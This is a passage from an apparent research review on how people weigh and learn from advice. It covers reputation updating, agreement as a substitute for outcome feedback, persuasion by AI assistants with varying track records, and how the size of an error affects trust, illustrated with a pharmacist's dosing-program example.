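| Rated honest | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Rated honest, from a helpful source | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Rated honest, from a suspect source | 0.48 | 0.44 |

Participants rated advice as deceptive more often when it was far from their own estimate, especially if it came from a suspect source. The warning therefore led people to dismiss more advice and made them more hesitant about advice they believed to be honest. The evidence for hesitancy is weaker in the second experiment, where the main effect may have been more frequent dismissal. The average weight people gave to advice would not distinguish dismissal from hesitancy.

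When participants trusted the source and rated its advice honest, they gave the advice almost as much weight when it was far from their own estimate as when it was close. In the first experiment, for each additional year between the two estimates, participants moved about 0.94 of a year further toward the advice. Part of this is selection, since participants could have put advice they found implausible into the other two categories. Even so, they often rated very distant advice from the helpful source as honest and followed it, apparently because they concluded that their own estimates were wrong.

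In the first experiment, participants' first answers were off by 19 years on average and the advice by about 8. If the two sets of errors were independent and followed bell curves, the best weight to give the advice was roughly 0.85. When participants considered the advice honest, they still gave it less weight than that if it came from the trusted advisor, and much less if it came from the suspect one.

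Suspicion probably made participants' answers worse by leading them to reject good corrections. In the first experiment, advice reduced their average error by 9.7 years when it came from the helpful advisor and by 6.2 years when it came from the suspect one. In the second, the reductions were 5.0 and 3.3 years. Neither difference was statistically reliable on its own, but both were in the same direction.

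This leaves people exposed to a trusted advisor that occasionally fails. Participants examined distant advice most critically when someone had given them a reason for suspicion, and an advisor with an excellent reputation gives them no such reason. However, the experiments were small, and the warnings concerned dishonesty. A pharmacist who hears that a dosing program makes rare but serious mistakes may respond differently than to a warning about dishonesty.

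### How the calculation changes the answer

The measured weight of advice also depends on how researchers process their data. People occasionally move away from advice, which gives a negative weight that researchers usually change to 0. If one person moves 20% towards the advice and another moves 20% away from it, the true average is 0, but the usual method gives 10%. Bailey and colleagues acknowledge that this biases results towards finding that people take advice, though they expect the effect to be small because most final estimates fall between the first estimate and the advice.

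Advice very close to the first estimate causes a different problem. If the gap is only 2 units, a judge who moves 3 units has a weight of 1.5, and a tiny adjustment can change the weight a lot. Researchers often exclude cases with small gaps or cap the weight at 1.

How they average the results can matter much more. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, asked 69 people to play a city manager who forecasts such things as the number of applications for a grant. Depending on the round, participants received a recommendation that supposedly came from the city's own AI system (enterprise AI), an outside AI assistant (personal AI) or a human expert. The researchers had written all the recommendations in advance. They then summarised the same decisions in two ways:

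| Source of advice | Pooled weight | Average of participants' weights |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise AI | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| Personal AI | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Human expert | 0.55 | 0.44 |

People seem to give advice more than half the weight under the pooled method, but under the other method they show the usual egocentric discounting, giving their own judgment more weight than the advice. Enterprise AI has the highest weight by one method and the lowest by the other.

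To get the pooled weight, Liu and Sinchaisri looked for the single weight that best predicted everyone's final forecasts. This method gives each decision an influence proportional to the square of the gap between the first estimate and the advice. Suppose a judge ignores advice that is 10 units away and moves 80 units towards advice that is 100 away. The two weights are 0 and 0.8, and their ordinary average is 0.4. The pooled weight is

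(10² × 0 + 100² × 0.8) / (10² + 100²) = 0.79

because the second decision counts 100 times as much as the first. For the other figure, Liu and Sinchaisri calculated a weight for each decision, averaged the weights for each participant, and then averaged across participants. They tried several rules for excluding small gaps and capping extreme values, and none changed these averages by more than 0.03.

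The pooled weights are higher because large gaps tended to go with large weights in this experiment, the opposite of Yaniv's pattern. This could happen if the people whose first forecasts were furthest off were also the most willing to abandon them, or if many people ignored advice close to their own view.

Neither column shows which source people trust most, because the differences between sources were not statistically reliable and each source advised on different tasks in a fixed order. The pooled weight is more relevant to an advisor whose failures are far from the judge's own estimate, because it mostly reflects what people do when the gap is large. But a few participants with wild first guesses can dominate it, so its 95% confidence intervals are wide (0.42 to 0.79 for enterprise AI).

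## How people learn from an advisor's record

After a few weeks with the dosing program, the pharmacist no longer depends on the supplier's description. She has seen hundreds of recommendations and may know how some turned out. What she learns from them depends largely on whether she finds out the right answers. People who get outcome feedback adjust their reliance to an advisor's record, though imperfectly. Without it, they often judge an advisor by how much it agrees with them, or fail to adjust at all.

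### From one result to the next decision

The judge starts with an opinion of the advisor, revises it after seeing how a piece of advice turns out, and uses the revised opinion to decide what to do with the next piece.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, gives the size of the revision. Suppose the program simply approves or flags prescriptions, and the pharmacist knows that such programs come in two kinds. Good ones are right 98% of the time and poor ones 70%. She gives hers a 50% chance of being good. If its first answer proves right, that chance rises to

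(0.5 × 0.98) / (0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.70) = 0.58

If the answer proves wrong, the chance falls to

(0.5 × 0.02) / (0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.30) = 0.06

Before she saw any results, she should have given the program's next answer an 84% chance of being right, halfway between 98% and 70%. That chance rises to 86% after one right answer and falls to 72% after one wrong answer. If she is right 80% of the time and her errors are independent of the program's, that one wrong answer should switch her from siding with the program in a disagreement to siding with herself.

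People can make mistakes at any point in this process. They may never learn how the advice turned out, or they may explain away a mistake by an advisor they already like. In an experimental study of financial advice, Agnew and colleagues (2018) concluded that first impressions and confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits existing beliefs, have a widespread effect on what consumers will pay for an advisor. People may also keep following an advisor they have come to think badly of.

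### Are reputations lost faster than they are gained?

In their classic paper *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) ran three studies of how much weight people gave to advice and a fourth of how much they would pay for it. They found that advisors' reputations form quickly and that people revise them asymmetrically, which implies that a good reputation may be easier to lose than to gain.

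This sounds like a bias, but a perfectly rational judge can show the same asymmetry. In the pharmacist's case, a right answer raises her opinion by 8 percentage points and a wrong one lowers it by 44. The same calculation from other starting points gives:

| Chance that the program is good | After one right answer | After one wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 58% | 6% |
| 90% | 93% | 38% |
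| 99% | 99.3% | 87% |

A person learns little from a program's right answers, because even a poor program is right most of the time. She learns much more from a wrong answer, because a poor program is 15 times as likely as a good one to make a mistake. It takes about eight right answers to make up for one wrong one. The imbalance is greater if she is already 90% sure the program is good, since her confidence has little room to rise. At 99%, though, a single mistake lowers her confidence fairly little.

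The asymmetry would disappear if mistakes were common. If good programs were right 60% of the time and poor ones 40%, a right answer would raise her confidence that a program was good from 50% to 60%, and a wrong one would lower it from 50% to 40%. The entire asymmetry that Yaniv and Kleinberger describe could therefore be rational if their participants expected advisors to be right most of the time. To show that people overreact to errors, an experimenter would have to know what participants believed beforehand and how often they expected a good advisor to fail.

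A rational judge who thinks an advisor's quality is fixed should reach the same opinion whether a mistake comes before or after eight right answers. Burns, Pothos and White found that negative items affect people's responses to later positive items more than positive items affect responses to later negative ones. If this also applies to advisors, an early mistake would do more lasting harm to trust than it would for such a judge. However, their tasks did not involve advisors, and order can matter to a rational judge who thinks the advisor may have changed, for instance after a software update.

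These calculations treat all wrong answers alike, whether the dose is off by a milligram or ten times too high.

### Agreement as a substitute for feedback

A pharmacist often never learns whether a dose was right, because patients recover or fail to recover for many reasons. She can still learn something about an advisory program's accuracy by comparing its answers with her own, as long as she is fairly good at the task.

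Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, give the formula for a question with two possible answers. If the judge is right with probability a, the advisor is right with probability b, and their errors are independent, then

agreement rate = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b)

The first term covers cases where both are right, and the second covers cases where both are wrong. A judge who is right 71% of the time will agree with an 80% accurate advisor on about 63% of questions and with a 60% accurate one on about 54%. A 20-point difference in accuracy therefore produces only about an 8-point difference in agreement. A judge who is only guessing agrees with every advisor half the time, and so learns nothing about which advisor is more accurate.

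How often a judge agrees with an advisor is nearly useless for detecting the advisor's rare failures. A judge who would agree with a perfect advisor on 71% of questions would agree with a 98% accurate one on 70.2%. Telling these two rates apart with reasonable confidence would take about 11,000 questions.

Judges can do better by taking account of how sure they were of their own answers. Suppose the pharmacist, who thinks her program has a 50% chance of being good, disagrees with it about a prescription. If she is 99% sure of her own answer, her estimate of that chance should fall to 9%, nearly as far as if someone had confirmed that the program was wrong. If she is only 55% sure, it should fall to 48%. Pescetelli and Yeung call this strategy the agreement-in-confidence heuristic.

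Pescetelli and Yeung tested it with the dot-counting task described earlier. In the first experiment, 46 people met four computer-generated advisors over 500 trials. Two advisors were right 80% of the time and two 60%. Half the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the other half heard nothing. Accurate advisors had more influence in both groups, and the researchers detected no difference between the groups in how well people told the advisors apart. With only 23 people in each group, though, they could easily have missed one. The group without feedback also rated accurate advisors as more competent, but that difference fell just short of statistical significance.

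In the first experiment, the advisors' errors were independent of the participants' errors. In the second, with 46 new participants, Pescetelli and Yeung varied agreement and accuracy separately. One advisor was right 80% of the time but agreed with the participant only 60% of the time. Another was right 60% of the time but agreed 80% of the time, because it repeated most of the participant's mistakes. When a participant's first answer was wrong, the more accurate advisor gave the right answer about five times in six, and the less accurate one about once in six.

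Without feedback, participants rated the advisors who agreed with them as more competent, whatever their accuracy. Accuracy still slightly affected how much the advice influenced them, as the heuristic predicts, but agreement had a larger effect. Feedback made accuracy matter much more, though participants who got it still gave some extra credit to advisors who agreed with them.

People also use agreement when they choose whom to ask. Jaquiery and Yeung (2024), in *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, ran nine experiments with 360 participants, who first received advice from two advisors in turn and then chose one of them for each question. When one advisor was accurate and the other tended to agree with the participant, people who got feedback overwhelmingly chose the accurate one. Without feedback, some people strongly preferred the accurate advisor and others the agreeing one.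 Participants could tell accurate advisors from inaccurate ones without feedback, but they leaned towards advisors who agreed with them.

Shared errors can therefore make a program seem more or less reliable than it is, as well as hide a wrong dose. If the pharmacist learned from the same out-of-date dosing tables that the program uses, every mistake they share will make the program look better to her. A program that used newer tables would give different doses where hers were wrong, and she might conclude that it was unreliable.

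### Advice that counts against the advisor

A judge can also compare advice with what is generally likely. If a program flags a routine prescription that is almost always safe, the prescription may be dangerous, or the program may be faulty. A rational judge should then consider both more likely than before.

In *Using Advice Without Considering Its Quality*, a working paper from the Toulouse School of Economics, Bregolin, Hopfensitz and Panova (2026) tested whether people make the second inference. Participants guessed the colour of a ball drawn from a jar of ten, of which six or seven were green and the rest blue. A computerised advisor named a colour. It was equally likely to be perfect (always right) or defective (right half the time). Participants guessed once with free advice, and could then buy advice from the same advisor for a second draw. They learned the results only after both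 guesses.

With seven green balls in the jar, a perfect advisor says "green" 70% of the time and a defective one 50%. Hearing "green" should therefore raise the chance that the advisor is perfect from 50% to 58%, and hearing "blue" should lower it to 38%. With six green balls, the figures are 55% and 44%.

Bregolin and colleagues asked 99 of their 307 participants for this probability straight after the first advice. With six green balls, 52% of participants did not let the colour affect their opinion of the advisor, and with seven, 42% did not. Some of the others revised their opinion in the wrong direction. With seven green balls, opinions after "green" and "blue" differed by 4.8 points on average, when they should have differed by about 21. There was no reliable difference with six.

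These participants usually followed the advice, and did so more often when it named the more likely colour. They used it to learn about the ball and mostly drew no conclusion about the advisor. Their demand for more advice also did not depend on what the advisor had said. Those who bought advice only some of the time tended to repeat their last buying decision if they had guessed correctly that time, even though each round had a new advisor, which made the earlier result irrelevant.

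The inference was subtle, and participants earned nothing for getting the probability right. But an unlikely recommendation is often the only sign of trouble a pharmacist gets before she has to act. Perhaps people learn more readily from advice that contradicts something they have seen for themselves, as in the dot task, than from advice that contradicts a statistic.

### Conversations with AI assistants

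Advisors in most of these experiments gave a number or picked an option, but an AI assistant can also argue for its answer. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how people learn about such an advisor.

Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. They then discussed five of these questions, one at a time, with an advisor for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The researchers had instructed the advisor to argue for a particular answer, true or false. The first four conversations gave it a record, which was 100%, 50% or 0% correct depending on the group. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's first answer. Jones and colleagues counted how often participants adopted the advisor's answer in that last conversation:

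| Experiment | Advisor | Feedback | 100% record | 50% record | 0% record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | AI | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | AI | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | AI | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4 | AI | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4 | Human | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

The first experiment, with 123 students, used OpenAI's language model GPT-4.5 as the advisor. The advisor's record clearly mattered, but after four wrong answers out of four it still persuaded 61% of participants to switch their answer on the last question. Each participant had been very unsure about that question, so around 40% might have switched by chance even without advice. Participants rated this assistant's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but many followed it anyway.

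When an assistant with a perfect record argued for a false answer, it persuaded 96% of participants. Following the assistant made sense given what they knew, because it had just been right four times in a row, while their own first answers to the final questions were right only about half the time.

The second experiment repeated the first with 128 students and no feedback. An assistant that had been wrong every time was as persuasive as one that had been right every time.

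Because the two experiments took place at different times, Jones and colleagues ran a third, in which they randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not. They also made persuasion harder: the last question was now the one that the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. With feedback, the assistant persuaded 67% of participants after a perfect record and 21% after a record of constant error. Without feedback, it persuaded 38% and 48%, respectively, a difference that was not statistically reliable.

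Some participants in the third experiment saw only a one-line hint naming the answer. With feedback, 25% adopted a false hint when the advisor had always been right before, and 6% did when it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. People therefore learned similarly from an advisor's record whether or not the advisor gave reasons, but they were much more likely to accept a false answer after a conversation.

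The dot-counters learned something without feedback and these participants did not, partly because Jones and colleagues had removed the most useful clue, which was whether the advisor agreed with the participant. In the first four conversations, every assistant agreed with the participant twice and disagreed twice, and the participant's first answers were right on two questions and wrong on two. Agreement therefore carried no information about accuracy. The dot-counters also had 500 trials to learn from, while these participants had only four conversations.

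Yaniv and Kleinberger's participants also learned about their advisors without feedback. As Jones and colleagues describe the task, people guessed the dates of historical events and saw an advisor's best guess with a range around it. A very wide range suggested the advisor was unsure, and an absurd date suggested ignorance. A date close to the truth might have jogged the participant's memory. A choice between two answers gives fewer such clues, and a fluent assistant can make an implausible answer sound reasonable.

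Participants without feedback picked up some signs of error. In the second experiment, the assistant that was always right persuaded them in 83% of the early conversations that began in disagreement, compared with 53% for the one that was always wrong. They also reported afterwards that the accurate assistant had made fewer errors. But their resistance did not carry over to the last question. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may have been sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

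Across all four experiments, arguing for a falsehood made the AI less persuasive only when participants were confident in their first answer. In the researchers' statistical model, the AI was about 17 points more persuasive when arguing for the truth than for a falsehood if participants were 90% sure of their first answer, but only about one point more persuasive if they were 50% sure. People usually ask for advice when they are unsure, which is when they are worst at spotting a false argument.

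### AI and human advisors with the same record

In the fourth experiment, the advisor was either another participant or GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, and everyone who received advice got feedback. Across all conversations, including those that began in agreement, participants ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with the human advisors 65% of the time. The AI was already ahead in the first conversation, before either kind of advisor had a record. When the two sides began by disagreeing, the AI persuaded 83% of participants and the human advisors persuaded 50%.

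A good record also helped the AI far more than it helped human advisors. The AI persuaded 90% of participants on the last question after a perfect record and 55% after a mixed one. Human advisors persuaded 51% and 45%, a difference that could easily be chance. Participants thought that human and AI advisors with perfect records had made errors about equally often, but a good record raised reliability ratings only for the AI.

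The study compared a strong language model with ordinary people whom the researchers had told what to argue. The human advisors often did not know the answer, and about half the time they had to argue against their own first choice. Even when their assigned answer was true, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI. One person, for example, said that helium makes a balloon "defy gravity". A knowledgeable doctor or financial adviser might have benefited much more from a good record. The researchers did not tell participants whether their advisor was human, but 94% of those who talked to the AI correctly identified it.

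Jones and colleagues conclude that people's trust in AI assistants starts high and is lost rather than gained. In their fourth experiment, among participants who disagreed with the AI, it persuaded 83% in the first conversation and 90% in the last, after a perfect record. This increase was not reliable. But the AI argued for true answers more often in the first conversation than in the last. When the researchers compared conversations with an equal mix of true and false answers, a perfect record raised persuasion from 74% to 90%. They had not originally planned this comparison, and a third version of the analysis gave a weaker result. A good record probably adds some trust, but trust has little room to rise.

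No condition tested an advisor with a long good record and one rare, severe failure. The records were 100%, 50% or 0% correct over four conversations, and a wrong answer had no consequences. The nearest case is the assistant that was right four times and then argued for a falsehood. This case suggests that people are very vulnerable to a good advisor's first failure. The experiment ended there, so it doesn't show what they would have learned from the failure.

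### Losing trust and regaining it

Seeing how an advisor's predictions turn out can raise or lower people's trust. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, a 2021 study of people making predictions with AI help, found that trust generally rose as people watched an accurate system perform. But when people trusted the AI on a case where it did worse than they would have done alone, they trusted it less on the next case, and their own error tended to grow. These analyses were exploratory, so they are only tentative evidence of cause and effect.

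Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, followed people for longer after a run of errors. Participants saw a simulated AI's answers to 60 invented questions, each answer shown with a confidence level. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgment, and then learned whether the AI was right. Normally the AI was right 70% of the time and more confident when it was right. For one group, the AI answered ten questions normally, gave five wrong answers in a row with high confidence, and then returned to normal for the remaining 45.

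Participants who saw the five confident mistakes went on to bet about 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in a group that saw none. In a further experiment, Dhuliawala and colleagues varied the number of mistakes:

| Confident mistakes | Average bet, to question 40 | Average bet, after question 40 | Correct judgments, to question 40 | Correct judgments, after question 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
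| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 87% | 88% |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 84% | 82% |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 80% | 86% |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 72% | 84% |

After five mistakes, participants recovered most of their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones but regained little of their willingness to bet, which reduced their winnings. Wins and losses were equal in size, so anyone who expected to be right more often than not would have earned the most on average by betting the full 10 cents. From the 19th question on, people who had seen no mistakes won 207 cents, those who had seen five won 158, and those who had seen nine won 118.

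A rough calculation suggests that a rational learner would also have regained trust slowly, but more fully than the participants did. Someone who started with no view and simply counted how often the AI was right when its confidence was above 55% would expect such answers to be right about 86% of the time after the first ten questions, 51% after the five mistakes, 76% by question 40 and 83% by the end. Participants' bets did not climb in this way. Their caution could be defended on the grounds that five mistakes in a row look like a breakdown, and someone who has seen one breakdown may reasonably expect another.

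A single confident mistake had much less effect, lowering bets by an estimated half a cent, which was within the range of chance. The same counting learner's estimate would have dropped from 86% to 76%. If anything, people may learn too little from an isolated failure and hold a cluster of failures against the advisor for too long. A rare failure is much more like the single mistake than the run of five, though the comparison with the counting learner is loose because bets are not probabilities.

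Dhuliawala and colleagues also found that when the AI gave five right answers with low confidence, people bet less afterwards, though the drop was smaller than after confident mistakes.

Distrust also spread from one kind of question to another. When the AI made confident mistakes only on mathematics questions or only on trivia, participants' bets fell by about 0.9 cents on the affected kind and 0.5 cents on the other. This is sensible if the same fault affects both kinds of answer. But a pharmacist who stops trusting a program's adult doses because it mishandled children's doses may be giving up good advice, and she may have trouble discovering her mistake. Dhuliawala's participants saw whether the AI was right no matter how little they bet, but someone who stops consulting a program no longer sees its good answers.

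People who have lost trust in an advisor may still follow its bad advice when they are unsure of their own answers. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, one assistant was always wrong. Of the participants who disagreed with it, it persuaded 56% in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth. The figure rose to 61% on the next question, the one participants were least sure about. The researchers attributed the rise to participants' lower confidence in their own answers. Similarly, a pharmacist who has learned to overrule a faulty program on familiar drugs may still follow it on an unfamiliar one.

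## Which errors cost an advisor most

People judge an advisor more harshly for a larger error, but usually not in proportion to its size. They therefore tend to prefer an advisor who is usually exactly right and occasionally far off to one who is always slightly off. Most of the evidence comes from guessing tasks in which large errors were harmless, unlike a tenfold overdose of a drug.

### Diminishing sensitivity to error

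Suppose that advisor A is exactly right nine times in ten and off by 60 once, while advisor B is always off by 5. Which one has the better record depends on how much worse a large error is than a small one:

| How much an error of size e counts | A's average | B's average | Better advisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| e² | 360 | 25 | B |
| e | 6 | 5 | B |
| √e | 0.77 | 2.24 | A |

People have diminishing sensitivity to error if each further unit of error bothers them less than the one before. For example, if felt error is the square root of actual error, going from an error of 0 to 1 adds 1 to felt error, while going from 59 to 60 adds about 0.06.

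A wins even if sensitivity diminishes only slightly. If an error of size e counts as e raised to the power α, A wins whenever α is below about 0.93. When α is 0.5, which is the square root, B wins only if A's one bad answer is off by more than 500.

We can also average the square roots of the errors for the two dosing programs described at the start, which had the same average error. The program that is always 9 milligrams too high scores 3. The program that is usually exact but in 2 of 100 cases recommends 500 milligrams instead of 50 scores 0.42, which makes it look seven times better.

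### How people rate errors and choose between advisors

Dietvorst and Bharti (2020) reported nine studies with 4,820 participants in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains Because They Have Diminishing Sensitivity*. Chicago Booth, the business school where both worked, describes several of them. In one, participants paid more to upgrade to a forecasting model with a better chance of being perfect than to upgrade to models with the same average performance and expected earnings. In others, participants chose between two models with equal average performance and preferred the one more likely to be perfect or nearly so, although it was also more likely to be far off.

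Dietvorst and Bharti also let people choose between their own forecasts and those of an algorithm that always followed the best possible strategy. The more unpredictable the task, the less often even the best strategy could be exactly right, and the more people chose their own forecasts. They did so even when they recognised that the algorithm was better on average, because they thought their own forecasts were more likely to be perfect. They knowingly accepted a larger average error, as they would by choosing A over B, though they may also have had other reasons to prefer their own forecasts.

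Dietvorst (2025), in *Understanding People’s Preferences for Predictions*, followed this up with 16 studies. Two of them measured directly how much errors of different sizes bother people. In one, participants imagined predicting that a flower would have five spotted petals, and rated how happy they would be with their performance if it turned out to have five, four, three and so on. In the other, they rated how happy a man called Jim would be after betting that a die would land on 1. These are the average ratings from participants who passed a comprehension check, on a nine-point scale where 0 is neutral:

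| Size of the error | Flower | Die |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.21 | 3.41 |
| 1 | 0.69 | −1.96 |
| 2 | −0.36 | −2.15 |
| 3 | −1.03 | −2.29 |
| 4 | −1.60 | −2.46 |
| 5 | −2.11 | −2.60 |

In the flower task, the first petal of error lowered happiness by 2.5 points and the fifth by 0.5. An error of four petals lowered it 1.9 times as much as an error of one. If the drop were proportional to the square root of the error, this ratio would be 2, so the square root fits these averages well. However, the scale ended at "very unhappy", which may have squeezed the ratings of the largest errors together, and no error exceeded five petals.

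People also differed in ways that the average doesn't show. About 69% of participants in the flower task became less happy in several steps as the error grew. Another 28% saw a prediction as either right or wrong, and reported only one drop in happiness, nearly always between a perfect prediction and an error of one. This pattern is much stronger in the die ratings, but they are little help in understanding how people judge advice, because a lost bet is lost whichever number comes up.

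In three further studies, each with about 500 participants, people watched two models make nine or ten predictions and then chose one to make a prediction that determined their bonus. The average errors below follow from the predictions that Dietvorst describes:

| Model that was sometimes exactly right | Alternative | Average error | Average squared error | Share choosing the sometimes-right model |
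|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 8 times in 9, off by 9 once | Off by 1 eight times and by 8 once | 1.0 against 1.8 | 9 against 8 | 87% |
| Right 6 times in 9, otherwise off by 3, 7 and 11 | Never right, off by 1 to 7 | 2.3 against 3.2 | 20 against 14 | 87% |
| Right 2 times in 10, otherwise off by 4 or 8 | Always off by 1 | 4.8 against 1.0 | 32 against 1 | 8% |

The first two rows show that people do not try to minimise squared error, the measure that penalises large errors most. In the second, the bonus fell with the square of the error, so choosing the model that was more often right cost participants an average of about 6 cents out of roughly $1.07. But both results can be explained without diminishing sensitivity, because the popular model also had the smaller average error, and people who weighted every unit of error equally would have chosen it too. In the first row, both models also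 failed badly on the same question, so participants could not avoid a large error by choosing the other model.

In the third row, nearly everyone preferred a model that was never exactly right to one that was exactly right a fifth of the time and far off the rest, so people care about more than how often an advisor is exactly right. A person would need an α below about 0.13 to prefer the second model.

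Another of Dietvorst's studies separates diminishing sensitivity from an ordinary dislike of error. The 501 participants made 20 predictions, saw a model's prediction after each, and then chose whether to use the model or their own judgment for a final prediction. Half saw a model that was always off by 1, and the rest saw one that was exactly right half the time and off by 2 otherwise. Both models paid the same on average and had an average error of 1, compared with 1.77 for the participants. The model that was sometimes exactly right was chosen by 51% of those who saw it, while 36% chose the one that was always off by 1.

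This is good evidence that people value the chance of a perfect answer, but the errors were tiny. None of the four choices matched the one between A and B, where the advisor who is usually right has the larger average error because of one very bad answer. The claim that people would choose A is an extrapolation from their ratings of small errors and their choices between models with equal averages.

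People also prefer exactly right answers when they make predictions themselves. In another of Dietvorst's flower tasks, past flowers had 3.2 spotted petals on average, but the most common number was five. Most participants (68%) predicted that the next flower would have about five. A different group chose between models that predicted the average, the middle value or the most common value, and 61% chose the model that predicted the most common value. Confusion probably doesn't explain these results, because people who were better with numbers were more likely to predict the most common value in the two studies that tested this. A human advisor who has to name a single number may therefore, like A, give the most likely answer and sometimes miss by a lot.

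### Why large errors may count for so little

Dietvorst discusses several possible causes but doesn't try to choose between them. People may notice the difference between errors of 0 and 2 more easily than the difference between errors of 20 and 22. They may have absorbed the standards of contests that reward only the best answers. Or they may remember past predictions roughly, as right, nearly right or wrong.

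The last possibility is especially relevant to an advisor with a long record. If the pharmacist remembers only that her program was wrong twice last year, a tenfold overdose and a 5-milligram error each count as one mistake. But memory cannot be the whole explanation, because participants who rated errors in the flower task had nothing to remember.

Preferences may also depend on how many predictions the choice covers. Participants who chose a model did so for a single prediction, and Dietvorst suggests that people might mind large errors more when they set a policy for many. If a program overdoses 2% of patients, a hospital that uses it for 10,000 patients can expect about 200 overdoses, while a pharmacist who uses it for one patient will probably get the right dose.

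Dietvorst recommends that people who build predictive models consider aiming for exactly right answers instead of avoiding large errors, because users would then be more willing to adopt the models. Greater adoption would have helped participants in the 501-person study, where people who refused the model earned less by relying on themselves. But a dosing program built this way could be more dangerous even if more people were willing to use it, because it could make more large errors.

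*People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring* offers some evidence on the other side. It reports a representative survey about how many errors people would accept from algorithms in three domains. An additional analysis found no sign that each further error mattered less than the one before. However, the survey covered the number of errors, not their size, so people could count every error fully and still underrate the difference between a bad error and a terrible one.

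### When errors cause harm

A square-root measure counts a miss of 450 milligrams as only seven times as bad as a miss of 9, even if the larger miss kills a patient. If people judge errors by the harm they do, the preference for A over B should weaken or reverse.

Most of Dietvorst's studies deliberately used what Dietvorst calls pure predictions, which have no consequences beyond the error itself. Participants still preferred exactly right answers when they chose between models with money at stake, but they stood to lose about a dollar at most. Dietvorst warns that when the consequences are material, people's feelings about the outcome may outweigh their feelings about accuracy. People usually avoid risk with money but seem to seek it with accuracy, and nobody yet knows how they combine the two.

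Higher stakes can make people wary of an accurate advisor before it has made any mistakes. Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023), in *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, asked 143 students to imagine running a business and to choose who would carry out a service. An algorithm would succeed 70% of the time and human experts 60%. Each student saw one of six services, rated how grave the decision was from 0 to 10, and earned an extra €4 if the service succeeded:

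| Service | Average gravity | Share choosing the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Weather forecasts | 5.5 | 76% |
| Matchmaking | 6.3 | 75% |
| Choosing recipes | 7.9 | 61% |
| Assessing criminal case files | 8.7 | 45% |
| Driving passengers | 8.9 | 52% |
| Reading MRI scans | 9.4 | 54% |

The algorithm was the better choice in every case, but 71% of students chose it for the three less serious services and only 51% for the three more serious ones. Filiz and colleagues had expected the opposite, reasoning that people think harder about important decisions and so would pay more attention to the odds.

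The consequences were imaginary, and only 22 to 25 students saw each service. Reading scans and judging criminal cases also differ from forecasting the weather in more than how serious they are, since people may feel that a human should be responsible for them. Filiz and colleagues also cite a conflicting earlier study by Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova, in which the size of the consequences of an algorithm's error, such as wrongly denying someone a job or a loan, did not affect aversion to the algorithm.

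These students were responding to errors that might happen. To compare how much trust people lose after severe and mild errors, an experiment must keep the number of errors the same and vary only their severity. Few experiments do this, and one of the clearest is about a household robot.

In *The impact of peoples’ personal dispositions and personalities on their trust*, Rossi, Dautenhahn and colleagues (2018) asked 50 people to rate 20 possible robot errors from 1 (small) to 7 (big). Putting a phone in the toaster averaged 6.2, and putting a drink on the wrong side of the table averaged 2.6. People did not always rate the most dangerous errors highest. Bringing a dishwashing tablet instead of a painkiller averaged 5.3, below putting leftover food in the washing machine (5.6) and revealing a secret to a visitor (6.1). If people overlook how harmful a mistake could have been, even a very dangerous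 one may reduce their trust in the advisor only a little.

The researchers then showed online participants an illustrated story about a robot called Jace, and counted the answers of the 154 who paid enough attention. Jace carried out ten tasks. In one version it made no mistakes. In the other four, it made three errors, completed four tasks correctly, and then made three more errors. Depending on the version, the errors were all small, all severe, small and then severe, or severe and then small. Finally, a fire broke out in the kitchen, and participants chose whether to let Jace deal with it, deal with it themselves, fight it together with Jace, or leave and call the fire brigade.

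After six small errors, most participants chose to fight the fire together with Jace. After six severe ones, most did not trust Jace and chose to deal with it themselves. Overall, the errors participants saw were moderately associated with the choice they made, and the association was statistically reliable. The number of errors was the same, so the difference must have come from their severity or from something else that distinguished them, since the severe and small errors involved different tasks.

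Rossi and colleagues found no reliable difference between early and late severe errors, but Rossi, Dautenhahn and colleagues later concluded in *A matter of consequences* that severe, early errors did the most damage. That paper combines a storyboard study of 154 people with a study in which six people met a physical robot repeatedly over three weeks. The evidence about timing is therefore much weaker than the evidence about severity.

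The robot, Jace, botched six tasks out of ten, unlike an advisor that is nearly always right. Participants in the all-severe version also saw it cause one serious accident after another, so the experiment cannot show how a single severe error would affect trust in an advisor with an otherwise excellent record. The result is also compatible with diminishing sensitivity, under which a severe error still reduces trust more than a small one, but by less than its size would suggest.

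*Understanding Algorithm Aversion* describes experiments that also kept the number of errors fixed, by telling participants about just one previous error by either an AI or a human forecaster. Their aversion to the AI disappeared as its reported error became smaller. This suggests that size matters even for a single error, but these were statistical prediction tasks in which nobody came to harm.

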